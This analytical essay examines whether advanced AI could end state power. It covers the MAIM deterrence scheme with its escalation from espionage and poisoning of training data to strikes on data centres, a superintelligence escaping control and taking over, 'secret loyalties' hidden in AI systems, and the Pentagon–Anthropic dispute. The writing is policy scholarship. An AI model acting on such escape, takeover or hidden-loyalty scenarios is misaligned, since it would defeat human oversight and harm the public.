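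The Pentagon's leadership has meanwhile concentrated on speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among AI researchers, alignment means getting a machine to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth may have meant that, or only that the department's offices need not all agree before acting. On either reading, he was more worried about moving too slowly than about what the machines might do to the department.

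### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence in place of a race. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. Under MAIM, a government that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

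Some analysts argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether or not it works. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the machine may kill everyone. Other states therefore have reason to act early. The analysts expect this to deter governments from trying for a monopoly, because each knows that the others think the same way.

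The threats rise in steps:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and break into their telephones and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with the training data, the finished model or the chips, so that the system turns out disappointing. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim may blame bad luck.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Attackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
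4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre or its power plant. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this will probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but MAIM depends on sabotaging a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, so a government has to act on a forecast. The rival can also rebuild. Iran went on enriching uranium after the Stuxnet malware damaged its centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use Stuxnet as an example of sabotage, accept that the result would be delay. They hope that governments will use the time to agree on a slow, jointly supervised route to superintelligence, and do not want the stand-off to last for decades.

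One objection is that nobody knows which project would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should make the order of escalation clear to one another and separate dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. But the order of escalation describes what an attacker will do and does not specify what will provoke an attack. The most natural trigger is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as the likely route to a monopoly. Companies may reach that point gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the large role that AI coding agents play in building new AI, and no single further step would look worth a war.

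A second objection is that a government may fail to detect the project it ought to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors think spying on most AI companies is easy, since one unknown flaw in a common messaging program may be enough. They add that governments can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival complied, without revealing secrets.

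In a table of policy choices, they recommend that AI developers protect themselves against well-financed terrorists, but reject as too strict a standard that would keep out the best spies of the most capable states. MAIM seems to need this gap, because a foreign agency could not sabotage a laboratory it could not enter. The United States and China would therefore have to leave what may be their most valuable secrets within each other's reach. Banks, who asked the Pentagon what defences exist against sabotage, seems unlikely to agree to that, and Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories locked down.

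Governments could also hide or scatter their computers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that burying a data centre deep enough to survive missiles would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Enemies could sabotage it during construction or recruit someone inside. These objections are strong as long as the best systems need enormous sites, but weaker against many small sites. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that AI development may one day need less computing power or be less concentrated, and they would then rely on the AI inspectors. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

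It is perhaps hardest to believe that a government would carry out the threat. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless computing. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

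Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on the assumption that officials fear a rival's superintelligence more than their own. It would also help a government that feared both, because the threat of sabotage would give it a respectable excuse to hold back. No government has publicly invited such threats for that reason.

### What a race would put at risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) mainly argues that the United States should avoid starting a race because it might lose, it might set off a war, or everyone might lose control of the machines. The paper gives one sentence to the possibility of a winner replacing anarchy with hierarchy, and the next adds that a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". For officials, most of the dispute about the end of the state is about these two possibilities.

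Rendall and colleagues agree with Shulman and Armstrong that a race would make such an escape more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors report that during the Manhattan Project the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 percent or greater risk of escape rather than fall behind.

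It is not clear that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Slotkin called it "actually a race", comparable to the nuclear one, and put China six to twelve months behind. Rendall and colleagues see little in China's public words or actions to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed anything like the secrecy that surrounded the atomic bomb. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that Americans, or people associated with them, had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. Secret Chinese projects may exist, which is why Banks asked about them.

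American chip policy is also hard to reconcile with a struggle for survival. President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In the 1940s the United States would not have sold the Soviet Union equipment for making plutonium. Officials may allow the chip sales because they believe the trade keeps China dependent on American suppliers, or because they want the money. Either way, they are treating advanced AI as a valuable and dangerous industry, and probably do not expect it to determine within a few years which states survive.

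### China and controllable AI

Chinese officials have said more than American ones about machines escaping human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls on developers to always keep AI under human control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

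The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024, lists among future risks AI systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and try to seize control from people. This is one of the clearest signs that people working for a major government have foreseen something like the loss of the state. They recommended testing and monitoring but did not propose ending the research.

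"Controllable" can also mean controllable by the Communist Party. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. These rules restrict AI to protect the state, but the threat they address is what citizens might read.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The controls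 fit the ownership reply, since they would give the state a say over who receives the technology. The exemptions suggest that the ministry was thinking of trade and ordinary security, because a government that expected these systems to end states would be unlikely to let companies publish them.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The American announcement refers to "Super Intelligence", which is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term artificial intelligence, uses the new one for AI of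 every kind. The White House said both leaders agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version of the announcement still refers to AI.

In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both men have good reason to want this even if they expect no Singularity, since a machine that misreads a radar screen could start a war. Human involvement would also keep commanders in their jobs and under presidential control. The promise has required little sacrifice from either leader so far. If they keep it when one side's machines become much faster than its officers, that will be better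 evidence that governments put their own authority ahead of military advantage.

### Calls to stop or slow down

The strongest public demand to stop came from outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories wanted it to last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Most of the attention went to AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but several people who had held high office also signed:

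| Signatory | Former post |
|---|---|
| Admiral Mike Mullen | Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Susan Rice | US national security adviser |
| Steve Bannon | White House chief strategist |
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland |

Mullen's signature shows that someone who once held the highest military post in the United States can want superintelligence banned. But he may not have signed to save the state. The statement's short preamble mentions people becoming economically obsolete, the loss of freedom and control, risks to national security and possible human extinction, and fear of extinction alone is reason enough to sign. Mullen had also retired, like the generals who called for nuclear abolition in 1996, so he was free to disagree with the government.

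Serving American officials have resisted international control of AI much more than AI itself. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The American and Soviet governments had behaved similarly over the Baruch Plan. These officials are defending their state's authority, as one would expect if the end-of-state claim were true, but they see the threat as coming from other governments and the UN.

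Countries without a leading AI project have a different interest, because they cannot win the race and would lose their independence to whoever did. On 9 November 2026 six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight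 within a year* (November 2026).

Neither initiative would stop research on superintelligence. If smaller governments believed a foreign superintelligence was about to end their independence, they would probably ask for more than testing where appropriate. Some may think the United States and China would ignore them anyway. France also has its own AI industry to protect.

### Peace through superiority

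Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the best-known argument that winning the contest could bring peace. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by building quickly, securing its supply chain and denying its adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would use this lead to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, it would isolate its worst adversaries until they agreed to give up the competition in return for the same benefits. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Cold War ended.

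Amodei returned to the danger of such power in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), arguing that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He was especially worried about mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and Anthropic's refusal to drop limits of this kind later led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic sells AI to governments and would gain from a policy of building quickly, which is a reason to read his argument carefully, though he has also asked for regulation that would bind the company.

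Amodei's plan combines the ownership reply with part of the end-of-war reply. War becomes unlikely because the coalition would be too strong to fight, so its soldiers can welcome the peace and keep their posts. The plan also depends on a machine that obeys the coalition, as Good's docile machine would. In Hobbes's terms, the losing governments would have peace by subjection. Amodei offers them wealth and safety, and some might reasonably accept. Germany and Japan prospered under American protection after 1945, although they had already lost a war when they came under it.

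AI might reduce war without one side dominating. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could make scarce goods plentiful, help monitor arms agreements and allow governments to make promises they could not later break. A rival could accept these uses more easily than domination because its government would keep its independence. But they depend on both sides having the technology, which Amodei's coalition would try to keep from its adversaries until they gave in.

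A Chinese official would probably read the plan as a threat, because the coalition would offer terms only after cutting off China's chips and building forces that China could not resist. Even if the coalition were sincere, Beijing could not be sure that a later American government would keep the bargain, and by then China would be too weak to object. According to MAIM, China would try to sabotage the project early. If sabotage looked too difficult, China could race harder or move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

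The phrase "eternal 1991" would make this worse, because 1991 is also the year the Soviet state ended. In 2013 the New York Times reported on a leaked summary of a speech in which Xi asked party officials why the Soviet Union had collapsed. He complained that nobody had been man enough to resist at the end.

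## 2023 to 2026: whether governments could lose power at home to AI companies or AI systems

A government can lose power at home as well as to another country. A company on its territory might come to control something that the government needs and cannot command, which would weaken the monopoly on force that Weber described. Or officials might hand over so much of their work to AI systems that they govern only in name. The American government has already fought an AI company in court, but the worry about AI systems inside government still rests mostly on argument.

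### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

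In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

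Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut out companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would contradict the first threat by treating Claude as essential to the military.

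Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and wrote that the company would never dictate how the military fights. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. He also designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, so two courts have ruled on much the same events.

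| | Narrower procurement law | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. The government first relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, then backed away from it. Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses the model, and its prohibitions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with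 Anthropic after blacklisting it, and that the government was still discussing work on its newer model, Mythos, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government also told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, so a defeat over one need not affect the other.

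### Control through training

The appeals court's reasoning has consequences beyond Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law concerned what the company does to Claude, not why. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

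Michael had also written that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that Michael had misunderstood.

The two courts' views of the facts are closer than their rulings suggest. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how the next one is made. An army also depends on a manufacturer for its next batch of artillery shells, but it can fire a few to check that they work. Nobody can yet test a language model thoroughly enough to know how it will behave in every situation a war might produce. The majority therefore identified a real weakness in the government's position.

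The government has this weakness with every supplier, however. Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that signs the "all lawful uses" clause still trains the next version of its model, and could put something worse into it than a published restriction. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe "secret loyalties", by which an AI system would appear to serve its users while advancing the interests of whoever built it. Amodei, by contrast, announced what he did not want Claude to do. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a demand, but it still depended on other suppliers. It could reduce that dependence by training its own models, though it would then have to trust the people who trained them.

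Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means something deceptive, and that Congress had not meant to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk.

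Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

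### Ben Thompson's argument and the replies

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argued in March 2026 that a government was bound to react in roughly this way (quoted in Gruber 2026). He holds that international law ultimately depends on power, and that a few capabilities are strong enough to limit even the United States. Nuclear weapons, for example, keep it from bombing North Korea, though it can bomb Iran. Amodei has compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson wrote, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a state takeover for a similar reason, that nobody would leave a decisive weapon in private hands.

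The blog Birchtree attacked Thompson for supporting a government that gets its way because it has the guns. But according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson meant to describe how power works, not to endorse the Pentagon's conduct. As a description, his argument is strong about what a government would do if AI were as decisive as nuclear weapons. It explains the events of February less well, because officials did not treat Claude as that decisive. Hegseth told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors, which no defence secretary would have said to the private owner of the country's only nuclear arsenal.

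The argument also treats the state as a single actor, but parts of it disagreed in this dispute. Lin, a federal judge, ruled that national security is not a "blank check" for punishing critics. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on Anthropic's side from 149 former judges and, in March, from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Some people who had run the armed forces therefore supported a company that had set conditions on how those forces could use its product, though, like the generals who called for nuclear abolition, they did so after leaving office.

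Civil-liberties groups also joined in. The ACLU and CDT filed an *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and others filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). They had an obvious interest, since one of the two disputed uses was surveillance of Americans. While Thompson asks what happens to a government that cannot command a decisive technology, civil-liberties advocates ask what happens to everyone else when a government can, especially if the law has not caught up with what the technology makes possible.

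The government also has a democratic argument, since voters can at least remove a president and nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepts that a company may decline the government's business. That principle would have settled the dispute in February, because Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. Hegseth went further and tried to stop other firms from dealing with Anthropic, which is hard to explain as a way of securing a reliable supplier.

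The officials in this dispute acted partly as the end-of-state claim predicts. They noticed a challenge to their authority while it was still small and responded with measures that could have crippled the company. But as the ownership reply predicts, they fought over who would command the technology and wanted to use more of it, and nobody at the Pentagon proposed that Anthropic stop making Claude more capable.

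### How much power the companies have

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal gives reasons to think that companies could become rivals of the state. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading companies also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government might be unprepared for a sudden advance. The companies could cut off a weaker state from their models or computing power in a dispute over taxes. If one of them built a superintelligence, Segal writes, it could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

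The spending comparison somewhat exaggerates the companies' position, because it leaves out military research and doesn't measure the ability to use force. So far, the companies have responded to pressure from the American government by going to court or complying. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on two newly released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Masnick (2026) reports that it did so because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about. Anthropic shut off access to both models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the episode as further evidence that the country needs a steadier system of regulation.

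Export rules failed to contain encryption in the 1990s because anyone with a copy of a program could pass it on. Such rules worked quickly on Anthropic because customers reach its models through computers the company controls, so it could cut off access. Officials could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. The state's control over AI companies therefore depends partly on how the companies choose to distribute their products.

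OpenAI has reportedly proposed giving the US government 5 percent of the company through a new public wealth fund, with no cash payment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI's last funding round had valued it at $852 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) says the talks were at an early stage in July 2026, although OpenAI had first raised the idea more than a year earlier. Trump said such a deal "could be a beautiful thing".

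This fits the ownership reply only loosely. An investor with 5 percent cannot normally tell a company what to build. Owning a stake also gives the government a reason to want the company to make money, which may conflict with its job of regulating it. The whole stake would be worth less than 1 percent of annual federal revenue, so it would hardly change the state's finances. These limits might not apply to a much larger stake in companies that did most of the country's work.

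In China the question looks more settled. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls the technology companies, although their interests do not always match the state's. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted a huge share sale by Jack Ma's Ant Group days after he had criticised them in a speech. Segal considers this stable relationship an advantage for China and wants the United States to establish a predictable balance between companies and government. Such a balance makes sense for the companies of 2026, which need the state's courts, contracts and electricity grid. A company with a superintelligence might need none of these, in which case it could abandon the balance whenever it wanted.

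### The narrow corridor

AI systems could also change a state from inside, without any company defying it. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier examine this possibility with a theory from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that freedom needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to restrain the state. They borrow Hobbes's name for the state, the Leviathan, and describe four kinds:

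- **Despotic:** the state has outgrown society's ability to restrain it.
- **Absent:** the state is too weak to keep order or provide services.
- **Paper:** the state has the outward forms of government and can do little with them, but people cannot hold it to account either.
- **Shackled:** state and society are both strong and hold each other in check.

Only the shackled kind of state is in the corridor. A country has to work constantly to stay there, because whenever officials gain a new power, citizens have to find a new way to control it.

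*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces several countries' histories on scales for the strength of state and society. Britain stays throughout in the corridor, where the two are balanced, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it because the state becomes too strong relative to society. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends near the bottom of both scales. Language models were very likely trained on *The Narrow Corridor* or summaries of it, so their agreement with the book illustrates its theory more than it tests it.

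Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor, towards either despotism or a state too weak to govern. They describe effects at three levels of government. At the lowest level, caseworkers, police officers and tax inspectors make judgements about individual people. A machine could make these judgements faster and more consistently, but using it would also remove officials who might refuse a cruel or unlawful order. Within an agency, power moves from many officials to the few people who design and adjust the system. At the top, AI changes how citizens influence the government, for example by helping them explain what they want or by hiding real opinions among automated ones.

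A government that gained all these powers before its citizens found new ways to check them could become despotic. If private groups gained AGI while the government kept its old methods, people might look to those groups for services and protection, and the state would gradually become absent. Officials would have no reason to see despotism as the end of the state, since it would make the state stronger than ever. They would have reason to fear only an absent state, and a government trying to avoid that would naturally move towards despotism.

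The three writers recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine machines with real human oversight, and rules that can change quickly. A fair objection is that the theory is very hard to refute, since it can explain a stronger state, a weaker one, or (if both sides use AI equally well) no change. The advice is also hard to follow because human oversight slows an agency down. This matters little in a pension office but a good deal in an agency trying to keep up with private groups that use unrestricted machines.

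### Hammond's case that institutions may fall behind

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had already argued in a series of essays called *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that governments might fail to keep up. He asked readers to imagine cheap glasses that let the wearer see through walls and clothing. People could change their customs and stop minding, protect themselves with special clothes and building materials, or let the government ban the glasses, which might take a great deal of intrusive policing to enforce. If they did none of these things, life would become intolerable, even though each buyer had a good reason to want a pair.

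Hammond thinks AI is a similar shock on a much larger scale, because it makes it cheap to gather information, monitor people and draw up agreements. Many public institutions work only because these things have been expensive. A court, for instance, can handle its caseload partly because most people with a grievance cannot afford a lawyer. If an AI system could draft a competent lawsuit for a few pence, the same court might face a hundred times as many cases and would have to change or stop functioning. Hammond compares the likely result to Uber's arrival in cities where taxi commissions had controlled the trade for decades.

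In *Ninety-Five Theses on AI* (2024), he also predicted that governments would be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian way once they realised that AI threatens their sovereignty. This is close to premises 3 and 4 of the end-of-state claim, and few writers have put it so plainly. He did not conclude that governments would succeed in stopping the technology. He wanted democracies to reform quickly enough to avoid both collapse and a police state.

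The taxi example is evidence both for and against Hammond's forecast. Uber ruined many owners of taxi licences and took power from the offices that regulated taxis, but governments adapted within about a decade. Cities licensed and taxed Uber, and some forced it out. The crypto-anarchists had made a similar forecast about taxes, but governments in rich countries went on to collect slightly more than before. Hammond would have to answer that governments had years to respond to each of these changes, and might have much less time if AI systems were improving themselves.

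He has also warned that adding procedures for using AI in government raises the risk that government will fail. This warning is in tension with the call for human oversight in the paper he wrote with Bullock and Krier. Both may be right, since a government can lose authority to others if it adopts AI too slowly and its own judgement to AI systems if it moves too fast.

### Gradual disempowerment

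In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by AI systems. They argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies and states have never been able to run without people and so cannot neglect them for long. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending.

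Their argument then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more and more work, including decisions.
2. Firms and agencies that insist on using people fall behind those that do not.
3. Money and authority shift to the systems and their owners, so strikes, boycotts and votes have less effect.
4. Institutions keep pursuing growth or power but no longer need to keep people well in order to get it.
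5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when companies use their new wealth to influence politicians who might have protected workers.

The state's important resources are taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues write that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". This fits Tilly's account of why European rulers bargained with their subjects. Taxes on personal income and wages bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. If machines earned most of the income, the government could collect the same amount from a handful of companies. If machines also did the fighting and policing, it would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. In his 1993 essay, Vinge credits Eric Drexler with the idea that governments might decide they no longer need citizens, and gradual disempowerment would be a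 slow route to that decision.

Such a state would easily pass Weber's test. It would have its territory, its laws and a firmer hold on force than any government today. Its people might even be rich, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer steer the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because machines make more profitable use of those resources. In either case the state would survive, but its people would have lost their influence over it.

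Evidence from oil-dependent countries is the nearest thing to a test, and it is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over much longer periods, reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. They do no fighting and little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to upset them. Legal rights and habits can evidently protect people whom the state does not need. But pensioners were once workers themselves and live in countries that need nearly everyone else, so their example is weak evidence about a country that needs nobody.

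Another objection is that AI could strengthen citizens as well as replace them. A capable and loyal AI adviser could help someone understand a budget, spot a false claim or organise a protest. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system do what its user wants is not enough, because competition would still push everyone to rely on machines. That reply would be much weaker if voters could use the same advisers to agree on limits, but they would have to agree while they could still impose those limits.

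*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, made in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and political calm. Millions of people losing their livelihoods might well disrupt all three, though whether they did so in time would depend on when they noticed what was happening.

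### Whether officials would notice a slow loss

Premise 3 of the end-of-state claim is that officials will foresee their replacement. That is plausible if a rival, a company or a machine openly challenges them. A slow loss is harder to see, and officials would have little reason to look for it early on, because they would be gaining power. They would have revenue that did not depend on wages, and software that reliably carried out their orders. An official who valued the institution above everything else, as in premise 4, would see it growing stronger. Officials would start to lose power only when AI systems were making the decisions and ministers were merely signing them. By then, much of what ministers knew about their own departments would come from those systems.

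Officials began to treat their dependence on Anthropic as a danger when Amodei refused them something, which suggests that refusals get their attention. The Pentagon had used Claude for well over a year under the two prohibitions that later caused the dispute. According to Lin's findings, it identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026, three days after Trump had ordered agencies to drop it. If an AI system did whatever officials asked, and did it well, they would get no such warning and would probably trust it with more.

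Governments can also be slow to act on warnings. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, so anyone with irregular earnings could appear to owe money. A tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that such averages did not prove a debt, but the government kept relying on them until November 2019. By then it had wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. It was this slow even though the arithmetic was easy to check and the victims had good reason to complain. A gradual transfer of judgement to AI might have no obvious victims, and few people might be able to follow the AI's reasoning.

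Still, Australian courts and campaigners eventually stopped Robodebt, and officials can look for a loss of control before anyone complains. An agency could record how often its staff overrule a system and whether they turn out to be right, or run an office without the system for a week to see what breaks. In March 2026 the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove a single AI company's products, a rough measure of how much it had come to rely on them. Removing every company's products would presumably take far longer, and if officials found that they could no longer do it, it would be too late to resist.
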